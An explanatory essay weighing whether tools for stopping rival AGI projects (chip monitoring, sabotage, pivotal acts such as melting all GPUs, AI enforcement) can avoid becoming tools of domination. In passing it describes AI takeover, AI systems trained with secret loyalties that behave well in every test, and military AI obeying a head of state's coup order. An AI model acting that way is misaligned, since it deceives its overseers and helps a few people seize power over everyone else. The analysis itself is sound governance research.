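# The risk that tools built to stop rival AGI projects become tools of domination

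## What it would take to stop rival AI projects, and how the tools could be misused

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Several companies are trying to build both, and some researchers believe that a superintelligence outside human control would probably kill everyone, no matter who built it or where. If they are right, it is not enough for some developers to be careful. Somebody has to stop or supervise every such project in the world, and the tools for doing that are much like the tools for ruling people. Researchers in AI safety and AI governance disagree about whether tools for stopping AI projects can exist without becoming tools for ruling people.

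The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, takes the starkest view of the danger. Its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* calls superintelligence "a global suicide bomb" and concludes that it makes no difference who builds it first. A pause by one country alone would not gain much time either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the US and China both paused but did not enforce the pause on anyone else, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

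Many people reject the premise. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, found that the book's argument left three questions unsettled. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, responding to Plan A, the proposal for a verified US-China slowdown of AI in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), doubts that superintelligence would bring anything close to omnipotence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expects superintelligence soon, but he rightly concluded in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that anyone who thinks it is far off should oppose Plan A and everything like it. Scher and colleagues answer that certainty is unnecessary, because a 10% chance of extinction would justify drastic steps. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad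 outcome at 10% or more, assuming that AI comes to outperform people at every task.

### The pivotal act

Older writing on the subject describes one actor stopping all rival projects through a pivotal act, a single large action, usually performed with a first AGI, that ends the danger from all other AGI projects. Arbital, a reference site for alignment theory, defines the term more broadly in its entry *Pivotal act*, as any action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. The entry excludes work that merely helps, such as curing cancer, but includes preventing the origin of all hostile superintelligences, even if the prevention is only temporary. It lists a world government with a powerful regime for monitoring dangerous technologies as a borderline case.

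The standard example is "burn all GPUs", which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, offered as an illustration in *AGI Ruin* (2022). People often speak of melting them instead. GPUs (graphics processing units) are the chips that do most of the calculation in modern AI. They are the core of what the field calls compute, the specialised chips and data centres on which developers train and run large AI systems. In this example, an AGI designs microscopic machines that spread over the Earth, find every GPU and destroy it.

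Yudkowsky does not recommend this. The machines would have to work in a very complicated open environment, which makes the task needlessly hard to do safely. He chose the example partly so that he could disown it when people took offence, but he still calls it "a mild overestimate for the rough power level" that a real pivotal act would need.

He thinks nothing much smaller would work because other developers would soon catch up. By his estimate, five others will be able to destroy the world within two years of the leading developer, and weaker ones will follow. An AI too weak to be dangerous would not stop them. He considers releasing a language model on social media to improve public debate, but rejects the idea because another laboratory would still finish its AGI six months later. If he is right, any tool capable of stopping rival projects is dangerous regardless of who controls it.

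Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who rejects such plans, describes them more bluntly in *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022) as plans for an institution to use AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force, which includes violating, or threatening to violate, private property. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* he argues that many institutions could reach the same result together without any one of them performing the act. He thinks this would be safer because of how laboratories and armed forces would react to one laboratory that meant to do it alone, though he grants that the coordination would be very difficult. MIRI's draft agreement and Plan A both use treaties to spread the work in roughly this way, but the work would still have to be done.

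### Four tasks and four tools

Stopping every rival AI project means finding each one, shutting it down, keeping it from restarting, and overcoming the people who resist. Melting the world's GPUs would shut the projects down, but chip factories could begin replacing the GPUs the next year.

**Finding projects** mostly means finding chips, because training a leading model takes thousands of them and only a few factories make them. Compute monitoring involves tracking where AI chips are and checking what their owners use them for. Scher and colleagues propose that governments trace chips through supply chains, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and challenge inspections. Their proposal would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. A government that knows where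 every large computer is and what runs on it can also find the ones its opponents depend on and cut them off.

Stopping a project whose owners ignore diplomacy and sanctions requires a tool that works at a distance. The usual candidate is cyber sabotage, and the usual precedent is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) based a theory of deterrence on sabotage, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Whoever owns code that can wreck a data centre's power supply could also use it to black out a city whose government has displeased them.

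**Keeping projects from restarting** is harder, because a dangerous project needs less hardware every year. Scher and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed to train an AI of a given ability has historically fallen by a factor of three a year. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval for runs above 10²². At that rate, an AI just over the ban's limit today could be trained without approval in about 4.2 years (3^4.2 ≈ 100). Eventually ordinary home computers would be enough, and Scher and colleagues do not want governments monitoring those. So their draft goes beyond controlling hardware. It also restricts research and has governments monitor the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the skills to do it.

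The drastic alternative is molecular manufacturing, a proposed technology in which machines build products, including copies of themselves, by placing molecules exactly. Nobody has built it. In Yudkowsky's example, these machines reach every chip on Earth, and they could in principle stay in place, copying themselves and destroying new chips as they appeared. The same machines could also destroy farms and rifles, or kill people.

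**Overcoming resistance** would, in the most ambitious versions, rely on AI systems that do the work of inspectors, police and soldiers. Scher and colleagues expect some actors to refuse whatever the treaty offers, and the treaty's halt might last decades. Maintaining it would ordinarily take a great many reliable people. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak and whose leaders had to convince them that the work was at least acceptable. A ruler with enough AI police would not need to convince people in this way.

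Few plans call for all of this. MIRI's draft relies on monitoring and ordinary state pressure, with disruption as a fallback. Molecular manufacturing comes from the pivotal-act plans. But even the mildest plan requires someone to control a system for monitoring compute.

### Four routes to repurposing

Repurposing means taking a tool built to prevent unsafe AI and using it to coerce people who pose no such danger. Carried far enough, it ends in domination, where one person, group or government can impose its will on others who cannot effectively resist.

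The simplest route to misuse is that **the holder's aims change**. Imagine a prime minister who sets up a chip registry because she fears a runaway AI. Six years later, with the law unchanged, she is losing an election and has the registry's staff slow down the data centres that host the opposition's campaign.

Even if the person who first controls the tool stays honest, **a successor or a faction could capture it**. For example, if two governments share a system that can halt any data centre on Earth, colonels who overthrow one of them could get the access codes. Hadshar describes a form of capture that might go unnoticed, in which developers give AI systems a secret loyalty to one person or small group. These systems would behave as intended in every test, and governments and militaries would adopt them like any others.

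**Permitted uses can also widen step by step.** Inspectors might at first be allowed to enter data centres only to look for illegal training runs. After a bombing, parliament might let them search for terrorists' files while they are there. It might then add tax records and later leaked state documents, with majority support each time. Scott Alexander, who defends chip regulation, gives a real parallel in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He writes that the American ban on cocaine led to no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches and sniffer dogs at airports. He also concedes that a less idealistic government could enact the parts of Plan A that concentrate power without the parts that diffuse it.

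Finally, **an outsider may copy or steal the tool**, even if its original holder does nothing wrong. Suppose a state writes a worm to disable a rival's secret data centre and uses it once. Engineers on the other side recover the code from the disabled machines, change the target, and sell it to a dictator who wants to shut down a neighbouring country's hospitals until its government hands over some exiles. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that mutual sabotage also requires security at the main AGI projects to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough to let rival states see in and do damage.

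A safeguard against one kind of misuse may do nothing about another, and may make it worse. Even if the tool's holder is trustworthy, someone else could steal it. Elections can remove a leader whose aims have changed, but they can also hand the tool to a worse leader. Secrecy makes theft harder, but it also keeps people who might object from noticing that the tool is gradually being put to more uses.

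### Domination with an obedient AI

The tools are meant to prevent an AI takeover, in which a system pursues goals that nobody intended and everyone loses control of it, including whoever thought they were in charge. Misuse of the tools is a different danger, because the system does what its operator wants and the operator uses it to dominate other people.

Barnett and Scher rate four possible futures separately on the risk of loss of control and the risk of authoritarian lock-in. They rate the global halt they favour as low risk for loss of control and medium risk for lock-in. Its lock-in rating is no better than that of a lightly regulated world much like the present, which they rate as high risk for loss of control. They rate a US national project to build advanced AI first as high risk on both. These ratings are the judgements of two people at MIRI, not measurements, but the halt's medium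 lock-in rating is more credible because they advocate a halt and had every reason to rate it generously.

Perfectly obedient AI would remove the danger of an AI takeover, but it could make it easier for people to dominate others. Rulers have always depended on other people, who may refuse to shoot or quietly obstruct orders. Hadshar argues that a large AI workforce would end that dependence, so a small group could seize a government without anyone else's help. In one of her scenarios, developers train military AI systems to be loyal to a head of state instead of to the rule of law, and the systems follow that training when the head of state orders a coup.

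She admits that this may sound far-fetched, since mature democracies almost never suffer coups and armed forces will hopefully be cautious about what they deploy. An AI that refused unlawful orders would restore some of the missing check. It would also no longer be perfectly obedient, and someone would have to decide which orders it treated as unlawful.

### The four positions

One view is that anyone with the power to stop every rival already has the power to rule, whatever they intend. A second is that the tools can be too narrow to rule with. Alexander compares Plan A's chip rules to the American controls on factories that make Xanax, which have not interfered with most people's lives. Scher and colleagues take a third view. They admit that a government could abuse parts of their agreement, but argue that going without it is more dangerous, since between one and ten people might otherwise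 control an obedient superintelligence. The fourth view is that nobody should build the stronger tools at all and that societies should spread defences and muddle through. *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe* supports this approach with the warning that "drastic measures also risk doom".

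## The view that power to stop every rival is power to rule

Some people think no safe version of these tools is possible, because the power to stop every AI project already is the power to rule. The argument has four premises:

1. A tool that stops every rival project must reach everyone who could start one.
2. It must prevail over states that refuse to stop, including states with nuclear weapons.
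3. It must last, because people can restart a project after someone shuts it down.
4. Whoever can reach everyone, prevail over states and go on doing so can also make people obey on other matters.

If all four claims are true, whoever can stop every rival can rule, whether or not they want to. Even if they never abused that power, everyone else would depend on their restraint. Most of the claims describe what stopping every rival requires. People mostly dispute the step from stopping AI projects to forcing obedience on other matters.

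### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

AI researchers describe this kind of power with terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the usual means of forming a singleton a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination.

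A singleton need not be a tyranny. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic and a superintelligence that enforces a few background rules and that people hardly notice. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), part of an online reading group on his book, one participant imagined an AI that let human development continue normally except for blocking existential catastrophes. Bostrom thinks a singleton could end arms races that independent states cannot end by themselves. His main worry is that nothing outside a bad singleton could correct it. When one country ruins itself, its people can emigrate, its neighbours may overtake it, and reformers can point to somewhere better. A bad world government would leave no outside alternative, and with good enough surveillance it might last forever.

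*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that a country with a decisive strategic advantage could use it to stop all other AI programs by force. This is easy to believe, since a country powerful enough to rule the world could also close laboratories. The argument that tools for stopping rivals could become tools of domination depends on the converse, that anyone able to stop every rival program could also rule the world.

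*Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* treats the power to stop every rival as the power to rule, partly because of how it defines a decisive strategic advantage. An actor has this advantage if it is able, and plausibly willing, to keep everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues to develop. Such an actor would eventually dominate the world. A treaty organisation could qualify without fighting anyone if it ran a joint AI project and punished countries that defected.

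This definition requires the actor to keep developing its own technology. A government that could only freeze everyone's AI, including its own, would not pull further ahead each year, so it would not have a decisive strategic advantage. A team that performs a pivotal act could meet the condition if it keeps its AGI while everyone else loses theirs.

The ability to destroy is also different from the ability to rule. In the late 1940s, only the United States had atomic bombs and the means to deliver them. Some senior officers wanted a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but the idea never went beyond a strategy exercise. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* recounts Eisenhower's objection that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." The Soviet Union did not obey the United States, and it built its own bomb. The reference entry *Decisive strategic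 advantage* notes that dominating others may be much harder than threatening to destroy them.

Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's explanation for this kind of restraint. People are reluctant to bet everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, and an AI might not be. However, someone with a tool that destroyed chips without killing anyone would have less reason to hesitate than Eisenhower did.

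Perhaps nobody will ever have this much power. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that an AGI might find the easiest route through an enemy's prepared defences, but that even this route would be "far from free". RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) sets out one view in which rivals invest and imitate until an early lead in AGI is gone, and another in which the leader entrenches its position permanently. If these doubts are justified, nobody will be able to overpower every state, but nobody will be able to stop every state's AI project by force either. A pivotal act would then be less likely to work, but a successful one would be no safer.

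### Armies and the people they protect

The fear that protectors become rulers is older than AI. *Friday, June 29*, James Madison's notes of that day's debate at the American constitutional convention of 1787, records his warning that the means of defence against foreign danger had been "always the instruments of tyranny at home". He wanted to persuade the small states not to let the union break up. If it did, he expected the weaker states to raise standing armies out of fear of their neighbours, and the rest to copy them. Governments give their executives great discretion in wartime, and he thought constant fear of war would have the same effect.

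Although he had just said "always", Madison made an exception for Britain. As an island it needed less defence, and it could rely on a kind "which could not be used for the purpose of oppression". He presumably meant the navy, since a fleet can sink an invasion force but is little use for controlling people inland. The navy was safe largely because it was directed at foreign threats, but a tool for stopping every AI project has to work at home as well, because some of the projects are there.

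In a related problem that political scientists call the guardianship dilemma, an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow her. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, cite a count of 260 coups between 1919 and 2004, nearly 9% of all changes of leader. But they think the usual reasoning is flawed, because a general who seizes a country also inherits its enemies.

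In their model, a ruler gives a general forces of strength *S*, which is his competence multiplied by his resources. Her own guards have strength 1. If the general rebels, he wins with probability *S*/(*S* + 1) and pays a cost *c* whether he wins or not. Then an enemy of strength *T* attacks, and a general who is still in place defeats it with probability *S*/(*S* + *T*). Ruling is worth 1 to him, serving the present ruler is worth *b*, and defeat is worth nothing. He stays loyal if

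*b* × *S*/(*S* + *T*) ≥ *S*/(*S* + 1) × *S*/(*S* + *T*) − *c*,

which rearranges to

*T* ≥ (*S*/*c*) × [*S*/(*S* + 1) − (*b* + *c*)].

The general stays loyal if the enemy is dangerous enough. The paper's graphs use *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.3. With those values, if the general and the enemy both have strength 4, loyalty is worth 0.125 to the general and rebellion 0.1, so he stays loyal. If the enemy's strength is only 1, loyalty is worth 0.2 and rebellion 0.34, so he rebels.

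In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a ruler who knows how strong the enemy is can always keep the general's forces small enough that he stays loyal, although this may leave the country badly defended. Coups happen only when the general knows the size of the threat and the ruler does not. If she is fairly sure the threat is large, she gives him a large army. If the threat turns out to be small, he has the means to overthrow her and little to fear from the enemy afterwards. McMahon and Slantchev therefore blame coups on uncertainty about threats, not on the threats themselves.

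McMahon and Slantchev were not writing about AI, but the general in their model could be an AI developer and the enemy could be every other AGI project. The developer would probably know much more than the government about how dangerous the other projects were, and in the model that gap in knowledge leads to coups. A successful pivotal act would also remove the enemy completely, which corresponds to *T* = 0. With the same numbers, loyalty is then worth 0.25 and rebellion 0.5. McMahon and Slantchev point out that the sudden end of a threat could put a government in grave danger from the army it raised to meet that threat.

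McMahon and Slantchev assume that the same forces are equally useful against the enemy and against the ruler, so their model cannot show that protection and domination are inseparable. They admit that the assumption does not always hold, and suggest submarines and fighter jets, which are much like Madison's navy, as possible exceptions.

The dilemma is also about the safety of rulers, not of the people they rule. A loyal army can still oppress the public. Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that soldiers can betray a dictator without a coup, simply by not defending him against an uprising, and this may be the best hope of everyone else. Meng and Paine argue in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that regimes founded in rebellion tend to last because their leaders share power with military commanders. An AI developer and a government could make the same kind of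 bargain, which would not benefit the public.

### Harm before anyone acts

Critch argues in *Pivotal Act Intentions* that a plan for a pivotal act does damage long before anyone carries it out. The plan might involve hacking competitors, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, running mass media campaigns against them, or threatening to do such things. A team with such a plan has to hire people who will tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world, and other institutions will not want to work with it. As the team grows, its members will know each other less well and start to distrust colleagues who voice doubts. If they get a powerful AI, they will feel pressure to use it quickly, before a competitor can stop them.

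Staff move between companies, so a plan to stop rivals is unlikely to stay secret. Competitors will fear for their property and perhaps for their lives, since a raid on their hardware could go wrong. Critch expects them to race harder and take more risks. A plan meant to make AI development safer would then make it more dangerous, even if nobody carried it out.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, in case an AGI escapes onto the internet or a country builds one recklessly, but he objects to AGI developers being the ones who plan to build them. In his view, a developer can show neutral and influential outsiders what its systems can do, and they will help bring in regulation. This would spare the developer from having to act alone, though someone would still control the tools for destroying hardware.

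The main reply to Critch is that outsiders may not help. Governments have not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, even though everyone understands what a plague is and the research involves much less money than AI. One reader of *Pivotal Act Intentions* asked what good it does to call something the UN's job if nobody can get the UN to care. This is a good reason to doubt that regulation will come in time, but it does not answer Critch's predictions about how a team planning a pivotal act, and its rivals, would behave.

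### Who gets the AGI afterwards

The computer engineer Wei Dai asked Yudkowsky whether a major government would back the team that melted the world's GPUs. If not, Dai expected the nearest authorities to arrest the team as soon as it acted, take its AGI, and force the team to use it for something else.

Yudkowsky replied that if a team somehow had machines that could find and melt every GPU on Earth without hurting anyone, it would probably not be much harder to make them melt other things, or to credibly threaten to. A government that tried to seize the AGI would then risk having its tanks melted.

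The best-known proponent of pivotal acts in effect concedes here that a team able to stop rival projects could also rule. He was explaining how the team could protect itself, but if no government can arrest the team, no government can hold it to its promises. If the team disliked a country's election result the following year, it could use the same machines against that country.

Yudkowsky said he did not know how to solve the political side of the problem, but he thought it looked much less impossible than aligning the AI. He could more easily imagine Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, forming a secret team or making an emergency pact with Singapore than imagine how anyone would align the AGI. Dai doubted that Singapore would be enough, because larger governments would be very tempted to take the AGI, and Singapore would be under enormous pressure after helping to destroy so much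 of other people's property. Either the team has to be strong enough to resist every government or some government ends up with the AGI, and in both cases somebody has far more power than they need to stop AI projects.

### The plan next door

A treaty looks safer because several governments would have to agree and could watch each other. But a critic in the 2026 online discussion of Plan A argued that for any such plan that prevents an AI catastrophe and keeps power dispersed, there is another that is identical except that it gives more power to the people carrying it out. The critic's argument is that those people will prefer the second plan and that the decision is theirs.

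The critic's example was zero data retention, a rule that the operator of an AI service keeps no record of what users send or receive. Plan A includes such a rule for some AI use, but the US and Chinese governments could leave it out and sign everything else. The treaty would restrain AI just as well, and both governments could read their citizens' conversations. The critic thought an alert public might in theory force them to keep the rule, but was very pessimistic about this.

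Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied that concentration of power comes in degrees. A consortium of several governments, some of them real democracies, would be much less bad than a single global dictator. He agreed that AGI concentrates power by default and that this will be very hard to resist, but thought Plan A did about as well as any other plan, with one possible exception. Dispersing power is one of Plan A's stated aims. In an 80,000 Hours interview presented by Rodriguez and Cox, he describes a decade of slower, more open development, partly to avoid concentrating unprecedented power in a few hands.

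Kokotajlo is right that degrees matter. Ten governments that can read everyone's messages are still better than one, since they will sometimes obstruct each other and people may be able to move between them. But his reply does not show that the governments would choose the better plan over the similar but worse one. Another critic doubted that smaller democracies would have much say in the consortium, because China would not accept being outvoted.

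The neighbour argument is stronger against some safeguards than others. If the United States hides a data centre, China has a strong reason to object, so each government will help enforce a rule that protects it from the other. Zero data retention protects citizens from both governments, and neither has much reason to complain when the other retains data. Such safeguards are the easiest to drop, and would need courts, companies or voters to defend them.

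The possible exception is Plan S, which *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* describes as a deal against all AI progress. The critic thought nothing short of it could avoid concentrating power. But it is unclear why even Plan S would avoid this, since a government that helps enforce a worldwide halt would gain even more by exempting a secret laboratory of its own.

### A tool that can only destroy chips

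Suppose somebody builds a machine that can destroy any AI chip on Earth but cannot see, persuade or arrest people. Whoever controls it cannot use it to find out who voted against them or to put anyone in prison. In this case, the power to stop AI projects does not seem to bring the power to make people obey.

The power to destroy AI chips would still give its holder some power to rule, because the holder could make threats. A country that runs its banks, hospitals and army on AI would give up a great deal to keep its chips. The holder could check that the country had obeyed without using spies, since repealing a law or handing over a province is public. The threat would work much less well on private people, who would not give up their religion to save a graphics card. So the holder could dominate governments, and perhaps large companies, but would have little direct control over anyone else.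 A government under this kind of pressure could still use its own police to enforce the holder's orders.

To remove the threat, the builders would have to give up control of the machine. They could release it with fixed instructions to destroy every AI chip, including their own, and leave no way for anyone to call it off. They could not then blackmail anyone, because they could not offer to spare anyone. A government would also gain little by arresting them, since the chips that ran their AGI would be gone too. Defenders of pivotal acts have suggested similar machines that destroy GPUs, are very hard to eradicate, and otherwise do almost nothing.

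People would try to get around the machine by designing chips that did not fit its definition of a GPU, and sooner or later one would work. A machine with a fixed definition might therefore not stay effective. To keep up, someone would need to be able to change the definition, and a person who could add a new kind of chip might also be able to add the computers that run a rival country's power stations.

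A machine that nobody controls could stop every rival project, at least for a while, without giving anyone the power to rule. This refutes the strong form of the thesis, that the power to stop every rival is *always* the power to rule. It does not refute the weaker form, that the two are hard to separate in practice, because giving up control of the machine makes it less dangerous to people but also easier for AI developers to evade. The problem is worst for a single team acting by force, which must also hold off every government that objects. As long as its members remain willing, a treaty can use weaker tools because it does not have to overpower them.

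## The view that the tools can be made too narrow to rule with

A treaty's weaker tools might also be specialised, and some people think they could be too specialised for anyone to rule with. They argue that a ruler has to identify his opponents, punish them while sparing his supporters, act before the rest organise, keep up with whatever his opponents do next, and get other people to carry out his orders. Stopping a large AI project takes much less, because someone only has to notice a building full of chips that uses as much electricity as a town and switch it off. Like Madison's navy, which could sink an invasion fleet but could not police a village, a device for switching off data centres might be no good at finding dissidents.

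### Five properties of a tool

How much a tool can be used against people depends first on what it can observe. A smoke detector and a camera can both warn of a kitchen fire, but the camera also records who was in the room. A ruler can learn little from a tool that collects very little data, even if he breaks every rule about its use.

A tool is also harder to rule with if **its holder cannot pick targets**. A town engineer who can close only the water main cannot punish one family without cutting off everybody else, including the mayor, but she could if every house had its own remote-controlled valve. Some proposals for AI would deliberately build only the equivalent of the main, so that no government could stop other countries' data centres without stopping its own.

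**Whether people can see the tool in use** also matters. Visibility does not prevent misuse, but it gives people a chance to object. A driver who finds a clamp on her wheel can appeal, but she won't know to challenge a tracking device that the police have hidden under her car.

Tools also differ in how general the underlying ability is. A house key opens one door, while a locksmith can open every door in the street.

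The last factor is **how many people must cooperate** to use the tool. Some banks have safe-deposit boxes that open only with both the customer's key and the bank's. Requiring more keyholders helps only if they are independent, so a second official who answers to the same minister as the first adds no protection.

Some of these limits are much easier to remove than others, and a narrow tool is much more reassuring if its holder would have to rebuild it to misuse it. A smoke detector has no lens, so no change in the law can make it film anybody. A camera that uses software to blur faces protects people only until someone switches the software off.

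### An AI built for one task

The most ambitious version of this idea is an AGI that does one job and stops. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that follows a series of human orders, each of which it can complete with limited effort and resources. The entry contrasts this with a "sovereign" AI that pursues long-term goals by its own judgement. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, gives the example of an AGI that can paint all cars pink without going on to fill the universe with pink cars.

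A task AI could ask its users what they meant, before and during the work. Its builders could limit its power to what the task required and would not have to explain all of human morality to it. Arbital suggests this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

One variety, the behaviourist genie, would model human minds very little or not at all, but could still understand matter well enough to invent molecular machines. Such an AI would be bad at propaganda and secret police work, though its users could still order it to build weapons.

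These limits mostly protect against the AI, not its users. They restrict each order but not the number of orders, so a team could have its AI melt the world's GPUs and then give it another job. Arbital acknowledges this problem and calls it moral hazard. The temptation to misuse a task AI lasts as long as people use it, whereas with a sovereign AI it comes mainly while people are building it.

The requirement for human approval might not last either. In a discussion below the entry, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that an AI that needed a person for every medium-term or long-term decision would quickly become impractical. He proposed one that consults a person occasionally and otherwise predicts what the person would say. That might work well for an honest user, but it would leave fewer chances for anyone to refuse.

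In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky himself objects that an AI able to perform a pivotal act must already be very general. Nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because driving either takes the same skill. The abilities needed to melt every GPU likewise have many other uses. He compares such an AI to a nuclear core, which stays safe only while people maintain the features that prevent a meltdown. He worried that the AI would kill everyone, but the same general ability would be just as useful to an owner who wanted to rule.

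Alignment researchers have imagined an AI that can only report whether theorems chosen in advance have proofs. It would be very hard to misuse, but nobody knows how to use it to stop a rival AI project.

In reply to Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo pointed out in 2021 that very narrow systems had already solved several of the field's "grand challenges". That is some evidence that hard tasks need less generality than people expect, but stopping every rival means beating opponents who adapt, which may require more generality. Eric Drexler, who popularised the idea of molecular manufacturing, proposes "open agencies" instead of one opaque agent. In these, people guide the work and delegate planning and implementation to AI systems. This could bring more people into each decision, though whoever directed the whole agency would still command all its abilities. *Keep The Future Human*,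 which argues for "Tool AI" in place of AGI, still treats concentration of power as a real concern.

A very general AI could also design a very narrow machine, such as one that destroys a single type of chip. The machine might be fairly safe to hand over to someone else, but the AI that designed it would still be in someone's data centre.

Yudkowsky's objection is therefore serious for pivotal acts. It has much less force against a treaty, because inspectors do not need an AGI to count chips. The worry about inspectors is that they could see much more than the number of chips.

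### Checking a bag without opening it

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes how to limit what inspectors learn. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces agreed standards about who can know what, when they can know it, and what they can do with it. In a simple case, it reveals the answer to one agreed question and nothing else. With a secret ballot, for example, the public learns how many votes each candidate won but not who voted for whom.

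Ordinary inspections usually reveal more than this. Someone who shows a driving licence to prove her age also shows her name and address. She cannot show only a cut-out date of birth, because the doorman would have no reason to trust it. Once he has copied the licence, she cannot control what he does with the copy. The club could hire a supervisor to watch the doorman, but the supervisor would also see her details and would also need watching.

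Ben Garfinkel, one of the paper's co-authors, gave a better example in a 2018 talk. A police officer wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. Without equipment, he can either open it and see everything inside or leave it shut and learn nothing. With a sniffer dog, he can leave the bag shut unless the dog barks. The owner can see that he used a dog and hear whether it barked, so he cannot easily lie about either.

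How much privacy this protects depends on how often the dog barks at harmless bags. Suppose 10,000 passengers pass through a station, one of them has a bomb, and the dog always finds bombs but barks at 2% of harmless bags. The officers would open about 200 innocent people's bags and leave about 9,800 shut. With a dog that barks at only 0.1% of harmless bags, they would open about ten.

Trask and colleagues divide such a system into five parts, all of which the station needs:

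- **Input privacy:** the officers do not see into the bag while the dog is checking it.
- **Output privacy:** the dog's response reveals nothing else. If it whined at prescription drugs, the officers would learn about people's illnesses.
- **Input verification:** the bag that the dog sniffs is the one the passenger takes on the train.
- **Output verification:** the dog is reacting to explosives and not to a nudge from its handler. Outside examiners could test it on bags that they had packed themselves.
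- **Flow governance:** nobody can change the arrangement without the agreement of everyone entitled to a say. If the police can retrain the dog on their own authority, they can have it search for cannabis next month. If a passengers' association also has to agree, they cannot.

Cryptography can similarly limit what a search of data reveals. Garfinkel gives the example of police who know that one person robbed three banks and want to find out whose phone was near all three. They would normally collect tens of thousands of people's records from the phone masts and look for a match. A method published in 2014 lets them see only the names that appear in all three sets of records. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes privacy-preserving checks on data centres too, using narrow-purpose hardware and a computing centre that both sides have verified.

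Drexler's essay *Security without Dystopia* (2024) adds further limits, such as a cap on the number of searches, filters on what investigators may ask, and permissions that need several people's keys. He hopes that together they can meet real security needs "without granting abusable powers". A cap would make mass surveillance harder, but even fifty searches a month would be enough to watch the leaders of an opposition party.

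A deeper problem, which Trask and colleagues acknowledge, is that a system can perfectly enforce a bad information flow, so people have to ask for whom the flow is ideal. Suppose a government replaces the station's dog with a scanner that reports only whether a bag contains a banned book. The censor still learns what he wanted to know, even though the passengers' medicines and letters stay private.

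Structured transparency can stop inspectors from accidentally learning more than the agreed question covers, but it can't ensure that the question itself is ethical. The risk of abuse therefore depends largely on who can change the question and how easily. Retraining a sniffer dog takes time and a trainer, while changing a scanner's software might take an afternoon.

### Chips and Xanax

Scott Alexander's July 2026 defence of Plan A in Astral Codex Ten relies on a more ordinary kind of narrowness. Under the plan, chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register with the government and accept inspections. Customers would also need permission to resell chips. Data centres would have to be secure against cyber-attack, and those that train AI would have to publish basic facts such as the size of their training runs.

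Alexander, who is a psychiatrist, compares this to the American rules for controlled substances such as Xanax and Adderall. Factories and pharmacies register, accept inspections and prove that they are secure, and pharmacists record each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. He complains about the forms and the occasional shortages, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs $14, and most people outside the industry never notice the factory rules. He thinks chips would be easier to regulate because there are fewer factories and bigger companies own them. He guesses that the rules would move the chip industry from about the middle of American industries to about the 95th percentile in how annoying its regulations are.

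He also points out that the United States has already taken some steps in this direction. Rules from January 2026 require chipmakers to check who their customers are and how well those customers guard the chips, and hardly anyone noticed the rules or called them dystopian.

The comparison with drug regulation is a good answer to people who imagine that chip regulation means police searching their laptops. A register of chips reveals little about anyone's opinions, and a company knows when inspectors have come. However, Plan A would eventually also let either the United States or China halt the chips in any data centre, whereas drug regulators cannot disable medicines that people have already bought.

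AI also differs from medicines in that people think and work through it. One critic of the AI Futures Project's plan argues that if AI becomes as important as the plan expects, people will use it to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns. A government with access to the data centres could then observe or obstruct nearly all of this. Printing presses would be a closer comparison. If a few large firms owned every press in a country, a government could register and inspect the presses without burdening any readers, and still be well placed to decide what people read.

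Alexander replies that AI companies already watch their users. OpenAI banned the account of a person who later killed eight people in Canada, and about a dozen of its staff had debated whether to tell the police. He thinks Plan A's rule of zero data retention for some consumer AI would give people more privacy than they have now. He may be right, but the comparison with Xanax is still weak, because inspecting a company whose staff can read what customers tell an AI is more sensitive than inspecting a pill factory.

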